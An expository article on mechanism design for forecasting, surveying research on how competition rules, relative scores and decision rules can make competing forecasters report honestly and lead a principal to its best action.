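Most real forecasting competitions pay forecasters for their rank, not for how far they outscore their rivals, and this can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 60 per cent chance, its only rival reports 70 per cent, and the better score takes the whole prize. If the forecaster reports 60 per cent, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by its own estimate it has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Reporting 71 per cent raises that chance to 60 per cent, because it then wins if the event happens.

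With more rivals, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) imagine an event with a true probability of 50 per cent. Alice reports 50 per cent, Bob 90 per cent and Charlie 10 per cent. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

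*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about doing better than a rival. They typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one, which makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for the exaggeration, but one who treats the reports as honest will be overconfident.

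Contestants do behave this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Can a contest with a single prize be honest? Witkowski and colleagues prove that it can't if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. There are only finitely many ways to assign the prize but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones. Their solution is a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning is

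(1 + relative score) / n.

If the event happens in the three-forecaster example, the forecasters' chances of winning the prize are 43.8, 36.3 and 19.8 per cent. A forecaster now maximises the chance of winning by maximising the relative score, so honest reporting is best. A forecaster who believes 60 per cent and faces a rival reporting 70 per cent expects to win 50.5 per cent of the time by reporting 60 per cent, and 49.9 per cent of the time by reporting 71 per cent.

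Those two figures are very close, so the lottery is poor at finding the best forecaster. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 99 hopeless ones wins only one time in fifty. When a contest has many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a lottery on each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster then wins almost surely if there are enough events. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events needed grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. They propose making each forecaster's chance of winning rise smoothly with their total score, which needs far fewer events. Forecasters may then misreport their beliefs, but only within a small known margin.

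Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that an ordinary contest does not necessarily become honest however long it runs, though organisers have often hoped it would. In their example, one forecaster knows that each event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, while its rivals know nothing and always report 50 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, the winner is whoever's report is closer to the share of events that happen. A report of 90 per cent beats 50 if more than 70 per cent of the events happen, while a report of 70 per cent beats it if more than 60 per cent do. The better forecaster therefore wins more often if it hedges by moving its report towards its rivals' 50 per cent.

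Over 32 events, the honest expert loses about one contest in 1,200 and the hedger about one in 180,000. The expert gains almost nothing by hedging but has no reason to be honest either, and when it hedges, its forecasts are off by 20 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters both stay close to the truth if each has a fair chance of winning and is unsure enough of what the other will report. They expect exaggeration to return when several good forecasters compete.

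A principal that wants honest forecasts should therefore pay each forecaster based on the margin between its score and the others' scores, and should be wary of adding a leaderboard, a promotion or anything else that rewards only the winner.

### Profit without risk

In the opening example, the middle forecaster earns 0.09 whether or not the event happens. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) shows that whenever the other players disagree, there is a range of reports with which a player cannot lose. When the others report 0.9 and 0.3, that range is 0.50 to 0.67. Someone who knew nothing about the event but could guess the others' reports would therefore make a safe profit.

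A forecaster acting alone still has the highest expected payment when reporting honestly, but two who cooperate can gain by misreporting. Suppose the forecasters who believe 0.9 and 0.3 both report 0.6. If the event happens, their scores add up to 1.68 instead of 1.50, and if it doesn't, to 1.28 instead of 1.10. Either way, their combined relative score rises by half of that gain, 0.09, and the third forecaster's falls by the same amount.

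The two forecasters need a side agreement to make this attractive to both, because each thinks the other is wrong and expects 0.225 from honest competition, which it would give up by reporting 0.6. So they also make a private bet. The one who believes 0.3 pays the other 0.36 if the event happens and receives 0.54 if it doesn't. If the third forecaster reports 0.6, each of the two ends up exactly 0.045 better off than if both had reported honestly, whether or not the event happens.

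Chun and Shachter (2012) prove in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that forecasters who disagree can gain by colluding under the quadratic, logarithmic and other standard scoring rules, and under both Kilgour and Gerchak's payment and weighted-score wagering. A website that gathers their forecasts could submit the blended figure for all of them, pay them what their honest forecasts would have earned and keep the difference, without knowing anything about the event. The principal bears the cost of collusion under ordinary scoring rules, but honest forecasters bear it under competitive ones, which gives them another reason not to take part.

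Lambert and colleagues argued in 2008 that a group, too, does best when every member is honest. This is true if the members share one belief, because reporting that belief maximizes each member's expected score. If they disagree, the group can make a riskless gain by misreporting.

Two forecasters on their own cannot profit this way, even if they disagree, because their relative scores add up to zero whatever they report and there is no third forecaster to take money from. This is a good reason for a principal to use only two, as long as the principal does not compete as the third.

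Even forecasters who share a belief could agree to report something else. If three forecasters believe 0.3 and all report 0.8, each gets zero, just as they would if all were honest. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024), which proposes payments meant to prevent collusion, finds this agreement unstable. Any forecaster who breaks it and reports 0.3 expects to gain 0.25, so the agreement needs trust or some way of punishing defectors.

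Chen, Devanur and colleagues remove the safe profit for a single player by paying each forecaster its own score minus the score of the others' average forecast, instead of minus the others' average score. In the example, the middle forecaster gets nothing because the others' average forecast is 0.6, the same as its own. If the event happens, the other two get +0.2925 and −0.4275. The payments add up to −0.135, so the principal keeps 0.135.

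Under the new payment, honesty is still the best strategy, players still expect not to lose by their own beliefs, and no one gains by using false identities. However, the payment no longer satisfies normality or exact balance, and forecasters can still collude. If the two outer forecasters both report 0.6, every payment is zero and together they are 0.135 better off, now at the principal's expense. With only two forecasters, the new payment is identical to the relative score, so the principal gains nothing by using it.

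### Forecasters who dislike risk

The argument for honesty so far assumes that forecasters are risk neutral, meaning that they care about their average payment, not how much it varies. Lambert and colleagues think this reasonable when the stakes are small. When the stakes are larger, even an ordinary proper score can fail to produce honest forecasts. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes that a project has a 75 per cent chance of success and whose pay is 100 times the quadratic score in the table. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50 per cent pays 75 either way, and a cautious enough analyst will prefer it.

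When forecasters compete under the quadratic rule, the safe report for each is the average of its rivals' reports, because its relative score is then the same for both outcomes. A cautious analyst who believes the probability is 75 per cent would shade its report towards 50 when working alone, but towards 90 if it expects its rival to say 90. Cautious forecasters' reports therefore move closer together, and the principal may mistake this for independent agreement.

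Liu and Saona work out which payments make a risk-averse forecaster honest if the principal knows exactly how risk averse it is. They assume that its utility from a payment z is −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means more caution. One such payment is

−ln(1 + (r − x)²) / θ.

The forecaster's utility is then −1 − (r − x)², which is the quadratic rule with a different constant, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. If the principal wants a single payment that works for every θ, it can learn little more than which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely.

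This correction does not work when forecasters compete. A forecaster can treat a rival's payment as a constant only if it cares solely about its own average payment. Otherwise, subtracting the rival's payment divides the forecaster's utility by 1 + (rival's report − x)², which depends on the outcome x. A forecaster who believes 75 per cent and expects its rival to report 90 per cent then does best to report 84 per cent.

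A forecaster that either wins a fixed prize or gets nothing wants the highest possible chance of winning, however much it dislikes risk. Witkowski and colleagues' lottery therefore keeps forecasters honest without the principal having to know their attitude to risk. With two forecasters, the principal can hold a separate lottery for each forecast, and luck will decide most of them.

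## Turning rival forecasts into a decision

Relative scores determine each forecaster's reward. The principal must also announce in advance a rule for choosing an action when two forecasts disagree. Hudson proved in 2025 that relative scores and a suitable decision rule together always lead the principal to its best action, without random experiments or rewards for good results.

The proof and all the results below assume that every forecaster knows the true distribution of outcomes under every action, while the principal does not. The results can fail when forecasters have different information.

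The forecasters report at the same time, each giving a conditional forecast for every action. The principal applies its decision rule, takes one action and sees the outcome. It then gives each forecaster the relative score of its forecast for that action. The principal only has to rank any two distributions over outcomes consistently, with a fixed way of settling ties, and doesn't have to put a number on any outcome.

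### What an honest forecaster can count on

A forecaster's expected relative score is still the others' average divergence minus its own, but now only the forecasts for the action taken count. A forecaster that is honest about every action has zero divergence whichever action is taken, so its expected relative score is never below zero, whatever its rivals report and however the principal decides.

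In equilibrium, no forecaster can have a negative expected score, because a forecaster with one would do better by switching to honesty. The scores sum to zero, so no forecaster can have a positive expected score either. Every forecaster's expected score is therefore exactly zero in every equilibrium. Without a rival, the forecaster in the running example gained 0.131 by steering the principal from action 1 to the more predictable action 2. With a rival that forecasts action 2 equally well, both scores rise by 0.131, so the difference between them stays at zero.

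Honest reporting by every forecaster is also an equilibrium under any decision rule. If the others are honest, their divergences are zero, so a forecaster that misreports gains nothing from them and loses its own divergence.

But dishonest reports can also give every forecaster zero. Suppose both forecasters put action 1's chance of success at 0.20 and action 2's at 0.25. The principal takes action 2, both forecasts for it are correct, and neither forecaster loses anything. Whether these reports form an equilibrium depends on what the principal would do if one forecaster told the truth, which the decision rule determines.

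### The optimistic rule

Under the optimistic rule, the principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast that anyone gave for it, and then takes the action that looks best. Hudson's main theorem is that this rule and relative scores are together "jointly quasi-strictly proper" whenever there are at least two forecasters. The term covers three things:

- Complete honesty by everyone is an equilibrium.
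- In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would have chosen if it had known the truth.
- Whichever action the principal takes, an honest forecast for that action earns strictly more than a dishonest one, and honesty about the other actions costs nothing.

The third point follows from the payment, since for any given action a forecaster receives a strictly proper score minus an amount it cannot change. The second point needs a proof. Hudson rules out overstatement and understatement separately, but the guarantee for honest forecasters allows a shorter proof. We start from any equilibrium and consider what would happen if one forecaster, A, switched to complete honesty.

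1. The principal, seeing A's new report, takes some action b. A now expects the average divergence of the others' forecasts for b. This can't be more than zero, because A was getting zero in equilibrium and no switch can improve on that. So all the others forecast b honestly.
2. Every forecast for b is now the truth, A's included. The best action looks at least as good as it really is, because A has told the truth about it. The principal nevertheless preferred b, so b must be the best action.
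3. The other forecasters have not changed their reports. They were therefore honest about the best action all along, and none of them made any other action look better than it.
4. Repeat the test with a different forecaster switching, and the same is true of A. In the original equilibrium, then, everyone is honest about the best action and nobody makes another action look better, so the principal takes it.

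The last step is where the second forecaster earns its place.

In the running example, the true chances of success are 0.50 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. Each pair of numbers is a report for the two actions in that order, and the scores are logarithmic.

| Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Principal takes | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | action 1 | 0 | 0 |
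| 0.20, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | action 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.25 | action 2 | −0.253 | +0.253 |
| 0.20, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.25 | action 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.60 | action 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, A tries the lie that worked for a single forecaster. B's honest forecast keeps action 1 ranked first, so the principal tests A's false figure and A loses 0.223. In the third row, A overstates action 2 and gets it chosen, but loses 0.253. A would lose less with a smaller exaggeration, but any figure high enough to get action 2 chosen loses A at least 0.131.

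In the last two rows, both forecasters lie, and neither case is stable. If both understate action 1, either can report the true figure of 0.50. The principal then takes action 1, and the truthful forecaster gains 0.223 from its rival. If both overstate action 2, either can correct its own figure to 0.25. The principal still takes action 2 because of the rival's 0.60, and the forecaster that made the correction gains 0.253.

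The logarithmic score is minus infinity if a forecaster assigns zero probability to something that then happens. If both forecasters do this, the difference between their scores is undefined. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) restates the theorem for two forecasters with the same beliefs and requires a scoring rule with a finite range. The quadratic rule meets this requirement.

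### What goes wrong with caution

If the principal acts on the more pessimistic of two forecasts, a forecaster may gain nothing by telling the truth. Many principals would prefer this rule, because acting on the more optimistic forecast sounds reckless. Suppose the principal follows it, and both forecasters again report 0.20 for action 1. If one of them changes its report to the true value, 0.50, the principal still goes by 0.20 and takes action 2.

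A forecaster can still break this particular lie, but only by reporting 0.50 for action 1 and a false figure below 0.20 for action 2, say 0.10. The principal would then take action 1, and the forecaster would gain 0.223. This fails if both forecasters report that action 1 is certain to fail. No forecast for action 2 can be lower than that, so if the principal settles ties in favour of action 2, neither forecaster can change the decision. Under the quadratic rule this is an equilibrium, and the principal keeps succeeding one time in four when it could succeed one time in two. Under the optimistic rule, a single honest forecast would lead the principal to take action 1, and the honest forecaster would gain 0.25.

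*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same difficulty for a reasoner whose beliefs come from something like a betting market among many simple traders. Such an agent, offered a choice between receiving 5 and receiving 10, may settle on 5, because a trader who predicts disaster from taking 10 can keep the agent from ever taking it, so the prediction is never tested. Designers of algorithms that learn by trial and error often deal with this by treating a little-known option as if it were as good as it might plausibly be, so that the algorithm tries it. The optimistic rule gives forecasters' claims the same benefit of the doubt, except that here the forecasters bear the losses from mistakes.

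### Averaging the forecasts

A principal who dislikes both extremes can average the forecasts for each action and take the action with the best average. Hudson proves that this mean rule gives the same guarantee as the optimistic rule, provided there are exactly two forecasters and the principal's preferences satisfy Independence. Independence means that a principal who prefers distribution P to distribution Q also prefers a mixture of P and R to the same mixture of Q and R. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this, as does someone with strict priorities, who compares deaths first and costs only to break a tie.

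Without Independence, disagreement alone can make an action attractive. The doctor with one organ and two equally needy patients, for example, would rather toss a coin than favour either. If one forecaster says that a procedure will send the organ to the first patient, and the other says it will go to the second, averaging their forecasts makes the procedure look like a fair coin toss. The doctor prefers a coin toss to either predicted outcome, though neither forecaster predicted one.

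When there are only two forecasters, each controls half of every average, which is enough to force a test of the other's forecast. Suppose the true chances are 0.70 for action 1 and 0.60 for action 2, and both forecasters report 0.05 and 0.60. If one of them honestly reports 0.70 for action 1, the average for that action rises only to 0.375, and the principal still takes action 2. But if the same forecaster also lowers its figure for action 2 to 0.05, the average for action 2 falls to 0.325. The principal then takes action 1, and the forecaster gains 1.50 under the logarithmic rule. Its false figure for action 2 isn't penalized, because the principal never tests it.

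The general argument uses the same trick twice.

1. A forecaster can always get the principal to take its rival's favourite action. It reports the truth about that action and gives the identical distribution for every other action. Its half of every average is now the same, Independence lets the principal disregard it, and the rival's half decides. If the rival's forecast for its favourite is false, the first forecaster makes a profit. So in equilibrium each forecaster is honest about its own favourite, and therefore nobody makes any action look better than the best one really is.
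2. A forecaster can also get the principal to take the best action. It reports the truth about that action, and for every other action it copies what its rival said about the best one. The copied part now makes up half of every average. Take it away, and what remains is the truth about the best action on one side and the rival's forecasts for the other actions on the other. By the first step, the truth wins. The forecaster makes a profit unless its rival was already honest about the best action.

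In equilibrium, then, both are honest about the best action, neither rates another action above it, and it has the best average.

With three forecasters, each controls only a third of the average. Suppose all three report 0.05 for action 1 and 0.60 for action 2 in the example. Even if one of them switches to the most extreme reports, 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, the averages are 0.367 and 0.40, and the principal still takes action 2. No forecaster can change the decision alone, so the false reports are an equilibrium.

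Two of the three could break it together. If both report 0.70 and 0.05, the principal takes action 1, each of them gains 0.75, and the third loses 1.50. Hudson's December 2024 preprint proves that the mean rule works for any number of forecasters if groups can change their reports together, and the published version repeats the point as a remark. A group can't expect to gain by cooperating when everyone outside it is honest, because honest forecasters never expect to lose. Still, the principal would be relying on cooperation among forecasters that it set against each other.

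The preprint also proposes a repair that needs no cooperation. The principal uses the average most of the time, but with a small probability it leaves out one forecaster, chosen at random. This doesn't protect the principal in the example. Suppose it leaves a forecaster out one time in a hundred. To overturn the lie in those rare rounds, a forecaster must report less than 0.45 for action 2, whose true chance is 0.60. In nearly all the other rounds, the principal takes action 2 and tests that figure, so the forecaster loses at least 0.045. It gains at most 0.010 on average from the rare rounds. The joint lie therefore survives, although the preprint claims the full guarantee for this rule. The published version omits the proposal.

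Being restricted to two forecasters is only a minor limitation for a principal, because the theory doesn't require more. The restriction is a reason not to add a third as an extra precaution.

### Drawing a forecaster at random, and seeking out disagreement

The principal can also pick one forecaster at random and take the action that forecaster rates highest. Hudson proves that this rule works for any number of forecasters and any consistent ranking of distributions. To see why, suppose, as in the proof above, that one forecaster switches to complete honesty. The principal takes the best action if it draws that forecaster, and otherwise takes the favourite of whichever rival it draws. The honest forecaster gains unless its rivals are honest about both the best action and their own favourites. A rival that is honest about both must have the best action as its favourite. In equilibrium, therefore,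 every forecaster recommends the same action, so the draw does not affect the decision.

This is a much milder use of chance than the scheme of Chen and colleagues, in which the principal must take each action with some probability. Here the principal takes only actions that at least one forecaster recommends. However, the incentive to be honest is weaker. If ten forecasters all understate action 1 at 0.20 in the running example and one switches to the truth, the principal follows its recommendation only one time in ten, so its expected gain falls from 0.223 to 0.022.

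Under the disagreement-seeking rule, the principal takes an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that honesty about every action is then the only equilibrium, so the combination of this rule and zero-sum competition is strictly proper, not just quasi-strictly proper. If a forecaster lies about any action, a fully honest rival disagrees with it about that action, the principal takes an action on which they disagree, and the honest rival has the higher expected score.

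In practice, slight noise ruins this rule. Suppose two honest forecasters both report 0.500 for action 1, but one reports 0.250 for action 2 and the other, through a rounding error, reports 0.251. The principal must then take action 2, which halves the chance of success. If every forecast is slightly noisy, the choice has nothing to do with what the principal wants. Hudson notes that under the optimistic and mean rules, a little noise still leads to an action close to the best for any reasonable preferences.

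### Which rule could a principal keep to?

Each of these results assumes that the forecasters know the decision rule and expect the principal to follow it. In equilibrium the forecasters agree about the best action, so the principal never has to act on a disagreement. But they agree only because they expect the principal to follow the rule if they disagree. The table shows what the principal would have to do in that case under each rule. It also shows, for the running example, the gain to a truthful forecaster whose only rival understates action 1, reporting 0.20.

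| Decision rule | Works for | Gain from telling the truth | What the principal must do when forecasts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | two or more forecasters, any consistent ranking | 0.223 | act on the more favourable forecast |
| Mean | two forecasters, preferences with Independence | 0.223 | act on the average |
| Random | two or more forecasters, any consistent ranking | 0.112 | follow whichever forecaster it draws |
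| Disagreement-seeking | two or more forecasters, no noise | 0.223 | take a disputed action, however bad it looks |
| Gloomier forecast | no guarantee | 0 | act on the less favourable forecast |

If one forecaster expects a new drug to cure nine patients in ten and the other expects it to kill nine in ten, then under the optimistic rule the doctor prescribes it. Hudson concedes that both the optimistic and the random rule are hard to commit to, because a principal may be unwilling to ignore half of the information. If the forecasters expect the doctor to abandon the rule and follow the more pessimistic forecast, they can sustain a joint lie about a good drug.

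The doctor's hesitation would also be reasonable. Forecasters who share all their knowledge and care only about their scores should not contradict each other like this. A stark conflict is therefore evidence that one has made a mistake or that they know different things, and the theorem applies in neither case. The principal still has to keep its promise, even though this is when it has most reason to doubt the assumption behind that promise.

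A principal can hand the decision to a program, which will reliably follow the optimistic rule. That seems acceptable for routing network traffic but not for prescribing drugs. When a person makes the final decision, the mean rule is much easier to follow, since most people would consider both forecasts anyway. But it makes the forecasters' task harder. Under the optimistic rule, a forecaster exposes any harmful lie just by telling the truth. Under the mean rule, it may have to give a false forecast for one action to get another tested, as in the example with 0.70 and 0.60. A forecaster that is honest by habit, or not clever enough to see the opportunity, would fail to expose the lie.

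The disagreement-seeking rule is the least credible. It would require a government to adopt a policy because two advisers disagreed about whether it would kill one million or two million people.

### Why no other payment will do

Several decision rules work, but Hudson proves that only one kind of symmetric payment does. Suppose such a payment is jointly quasi-strictly proper whatever the principal's preferences, given a suitable decision rule for each set of preferences. Then it must give every forecaster its relative score under some symmetric, strictly proper rule, plus a bonus, possibly zero, that depends only on what the others reported. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident and that a designer has to include them deliberately. How far this conclusion applies depends on the theorem's conditions, each of which excludes some payments.

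Symmetry here covers relabelling the actions and the forecasters as well as the outcomes. This excludes Othman and Sandholm's bonus for success and every other payment for results, because they treat good outcomes differently from bad ones. It also excludes giving the forecasters different jobs, such as paying one for its recommendation and the other for its forecast. Those schemes work for some principals. The theorem shows only that they need the principal's rating of the outcome, which relative scores do not need.

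The payment must also work for every set of preferences, since a simpler payment rule would be enough for some principals. An airline that only wants the timetable with the most predictable demand could pay for forecasts with an ordinary logarithmic score, because the forecasters would steer it towards predictable timetables, the outcome it wants.

The remaining condition is that honesty about the chosen action must be strictly best even when rivals depart from equilibrium. The 2024 preprint states the uniqueness theorem without this condition, but a small change to the payment shows why it is needed. Suppose the principal pays two forecasters their relative scores, but doubles the stakes whenever their forecasts for the chosen action differ by more than 50 percentage points. An honest forecaster still never expects to lose, so the proof for the optimistic rule still works and every equilibrium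 leads to the best action. But the payment does not have the required form, and honesty is not always the best strategy under it. If the true chance is 50 per cent and a rival reports 95 per cent, an honest forecaster expects to earn 0.20 under the quadratic rule, while one that reports 44 per cent doubles the stakes and expects 0.40. The published definition excludes payments like this.

With the bonus, the payments no longer sum to zero. But the bonus doesn't change the equilibria, because no forecaster can change its own bonus, just as none can change a fixed fee for taking part. The preprint's formula allows only a fixed fee as the bonus, while the published version allows any function of the rivals' reports.

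A bonus does harm if it depends on the action, because the forecasters influence which action the principal takes. Suppose each forecaster in the running example receives an extra 0.20 whenever the principal takes action 2. One of them can then report 0.51 for action 2 and get it chosen. That forecaster loses 0.141 through its false forecast but receives the 0.20 bonus, for a net gain of 0.059.

Even a permitted bonus can encourage forecasters to collude. Suppose the principal pays each forecaster a tenth of the probability that its rival gave action 1. Neither can raise its own bonus, but each can raise the other's, so two forecasters that trust each other would both gain by slightly exaggerating that probability. A fixed fee avoids this problem, and it is hard to see what a principal would gain from anything more elaborate.

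### When the forecasts are too long to compare

Every decision rule here assumes that the principal can compare two forecasts and say which it prefers. Oesterheld raised the difficulty of this comparison as a problem for competition, and it is a real problem when the forecasts cover thousands of outcomes. Hudson and colleagues propose that the forecasters also compete over how to group the outcomes, so that the principal sees only the distinctions that matter to its choice.

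Their example is a firm that must either keep its old software or install a new version:

| Outcome | Value to the firm | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the forecaster reports all four outcomes separately, the old software is worth 7.60 on average and the new version 7.45, so the firm should keep the old software. If the forecaster merges the two successes into one category, and the firm treats the outcomes within a category as equally likely, the values become 7.90 and 7.38, and the firm still keeps the old software. If the forecaster also merges the two failures, the values become 7.40 and 7.75, and the firm mistakenly installs the new version.

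A single forecaster has no general incentive to group outcomes in the way that best serves the decision. When no difference between outcomes could change the decision, the ideal report groups them all together. To encourage that report, the firm's payment must make it the most profitable one. The forecaster will then also give it when the differences do matter, and the firm can't tell these cases apart because it sees the result of only one action.

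With two forecasters, the first proposes a grouping, and the second may either repeat it or split it further. Each grouping has a simplicity score between 0 and 1. If the decision is the same under both groupings, the first forecaster receives

2 × (simplicity of the first grouping) − (simplicity of the second),

and the second forecaster loses the same amount. If the second grouping changes the decision, the first forecaster also pays the second a penalty of 4, which is more than simplicity could ever bring in.

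Let simplicity be 1 minus a quarter of the number of categories. If the first forecaster reports only success and failure, the second changes the decision by splitting the failures into two kinds, and the first receives 2 × 0.5 − 0.25 − 4 = −3.25. If the first forecaster reports the two kinds of failure separately, there are three categories, the fewest for which no further split can change the decision. The second forecaster then does best to repeat these categories, and the first receives 0.25.

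Hudson and colleagues also describe a version in which the first forecaster may answer the challenge by splitting the categories once more. This produces the simplest grouping that leads to the right decision, but that grouping can reveal little about the options. In the software example, it is a single category containing every outcome. The two options then look identical, and the firm keeps the old software only because that is its default. The firm makes the correct decision without learning why it is correct.

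To obtain forecasts along with the grouping, Hudson and colleagues add relative scores and an optimistic choice between the two forecasters' predictions. When the predictions would lead to different actions, they scale up the relative scores until a forecaster would lose more from a false forecast than it could gain from the contest over grouping. The guarantee again requires both forecasters to have the same beliefs. The principal must also be able to say what it would decide under each grouping, which is a much smaller task than reading the full forecasts.

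## Handling many options and the options not taken

A principal who chooses among eight treatments sees the result of one. Relative scores cover only that treatment, so each forecaster's other seven forecasts are never tested, and a dishonest forecaster may lose nothing on them. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about every action the principal might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the other actions. Under the optimistic rule, competition guarantees only observational correctness.

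Some principals also need accurate forecasts for the options they don't take. Hudson gives the example of developers who train an AI system to propose actions. They can carry out only one proposal at a time, so they grade the others by their forecast outcomes, and false forecasts would teach the system to propose the wrong actions.

A small extra reward can also make an otherwise honest forecaster lie about untested actions. In the contest over grouping outcomes, Hudson and colleagues therefore require a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the forecasts, such as the number of categories. If the measure instead rewarded near-certain forecasts, a forecaster could raise its score by claiming near-certainty about actions that nobody will take.

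### How far a forecaster can lie

A forecaster can lie only so far about an untaken action, because a rival may be able to get that action taken and gain from the lie. In the running example, the principal takes action 1, which succeeds half the time. Suppose forecaster B reports 0.02 for action 2, whose true chance is 0.25. Under the optimistic rule, forecaster A can get action 2 taken by reporting slightly more than 0.50 for it. Under the logarithmic rule, this exaggeration lowers A's expected score by about 0.131, but B's report lowers B's by 0.43, so A gains about 0.30 over B.

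A profits whenever B's divergence is greater than 0.131. A report below the truth reaches that divergence at about 0.08. Reports above the truth are limited to 0.50, because any higher report would cause action 2 to be taken and tested. In equilibrium, a forecaster can therefore report anything from about 0.08 to 0.50 for action 2.

As Hudson points out, the limits depend on the scoring rule. The table gives the range of reports that can occur in equilibrium for three pairs of actions.

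| True chance, action taken | True chance, other action | Range for other action, logarithmic | Range for other action, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 8% to 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 40% to 50% | 40% to 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 55% to 95% | 65% to 95% |

In the running example, the quadratic rule lets a forecaster claim that action 2 is certain to fail. In the last row, however, the quadratic rule is stricter. To expose a lie there, a rival must claim a 95 per cent chance of success for an action that fails one time in five, and the logarithmic rule penalizes that claim heavily. The best rule therefore depends on which probabilities the principal expects. Under both rules, forecasts must be fairly accurate for actions that are nearly as good as the best one, and these are often the forecasts a principal most wants.

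The possibility of a very good outcome narrows the range further. Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal, and a third outcome, which never follows action 2, would be worth 100. A rival can then get action 2 taken by giving that outcome a probability of 0.25%. This lowers the rival's score by only 0.0025 under the logarithmic rule, so a forecaster that gives the third outcome zero probability must keep its reported probability of success between 0.22 and 0.28.

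Adding a third forecaster widens the range, because the divergence of a single dishonest forecaster then counts only half as much in each rival's relative score. In the running example, the lower limit falls from 0.08 to about 0.04.

The mean rule is stricter than the optimistic rule here, because a rival can report a low figure for action 1 without penalty while getting action 2 tested. If B reports 0.30 for action 2, A can report 0 for action 1 and the true 0.25 for action 2. The averages are then 0.25 and 0.275, the principal takes action 2, and A gains 0.006. If B reports 0.20 instead, A must report slightly more than 0.30 for action 2, but still gains 0.001. Under the logarithmic rule, A can beat every other false figure for action 2 in this example in the same way. But when the other action is much worse than the best one, the mean rule also allows false reports.

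### Trying only acceptable actions

A principal who wants exact forecasts for more than one action can sometimes choose at random, rather than always taking the best action. With a single forecaster, Chen and colleagues' scheme had to give every action, including terrible ones, some chance of being chosen. Hudson shows that with competing forecasters, the principal can choose at random from only the actions it would be willing to take.

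Suppose we add to the running example a third action that succeeds only one time in a hundred. The principal announces that it will consider only actions that at least one forecaster gives a 0.20 or higher chance of success. It will take the best of these actions with probability 0.99, and otherwise draw at random from the others that qualify. In equilibrium, both forecasters report exactly 0.50 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. They can report any figure below 0.20 for action 3, which the principal never takes.

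The result requires relative scores, a principal who looks only at the most favourable forecast for each action, and a method of drawing that meets three conditions:

1. If a forecaster makes its report for an action more favourable, an action that had some chance of being taken still has some chance.
2. If a forecaster makes its report for an action less favourable, no other action loses its chance of being taken.
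3. If a forecaster changes its report for an action that has no chance either before or after the change, the probabilities of all the other actions stay the same.

Under conditions 1 and 2, every forecaster is honest in equilibrium about every action that has any chance of being taken. If condition 3 also holds, the principal takes each action with the same probability as if it knew the truth.

With two forecasters, each expects zero overall in equilibrium. If one expected to lose on some actions and gain on others, it could copy its rival's forecasts wherever it expected to lose. Copying a more favourable forecast would not affect the principal's decision, because the principal was already using that forecast. Copying a less favourable one might make an action look worse, but by condition 2 the actions on which the forecaster gains would keep their chance of being taken. The forecaster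 would then expect to gain overall, which is impossible in equilibrium, so each must expect zero on every action that might be taken. They also can't both have misreported such an action by the same amount, because one could then gain by correcting its forecast.

The conditions exclude some natural methods. Suppose three actions succeed with probabilities 0.50, 0.28 and 0.10, and the principal is willing to try any action with an above-average forecast. The average is 0.293, so only the first action qualifies. If both forecasters report 0.05 for the worst action, the average falls to 0.277 and the principal becomes willing to try the action with a 0.28 chance. Neither forecaster is penalized for the lie, because the worst action still has no chance of being taken. This method breaks condition 3, but a fixed threshold meets all three conditions.

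Drawing only from acceptable actions wouldn't be safe with a single forecaster, because the forecaster could lie to get an action excluded. In the running example, a lone forecaster paid under Chen and colleagues' scheme could report 0.10 for action 1. With the 20 per cent threshold, the principal would then always take action 2, and the forecaster's expected payment would rise from −1.255 to −0.562. With two forecasters, an honest rival's report keeps action 1 in the draw.

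Competition also removes the need to divide scores by the probability of each action, so the payments stay small and the principal does not have to know the exact probabilities. However, the incentive to be honest is weak for actions that the principal seldom takes. If a forecaster reports 0.08 for action 2 and the principal takes it one time in a hundred, the lie lowers the forecaster's score by an average of 0.0013 per round. The chance variation in the average score takes about 2,000 rounds to shrink to that size. The draw is therefore more useful for training an AI system over many decisions than for questioning a panel of experts about one.

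### Options that leave too much open

Everything so far assumes that the forecast has no influence on the outcome once the principal has chosen an action. This assumption fails when the action is described vaguely. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecaster who predicts that the diner won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap.

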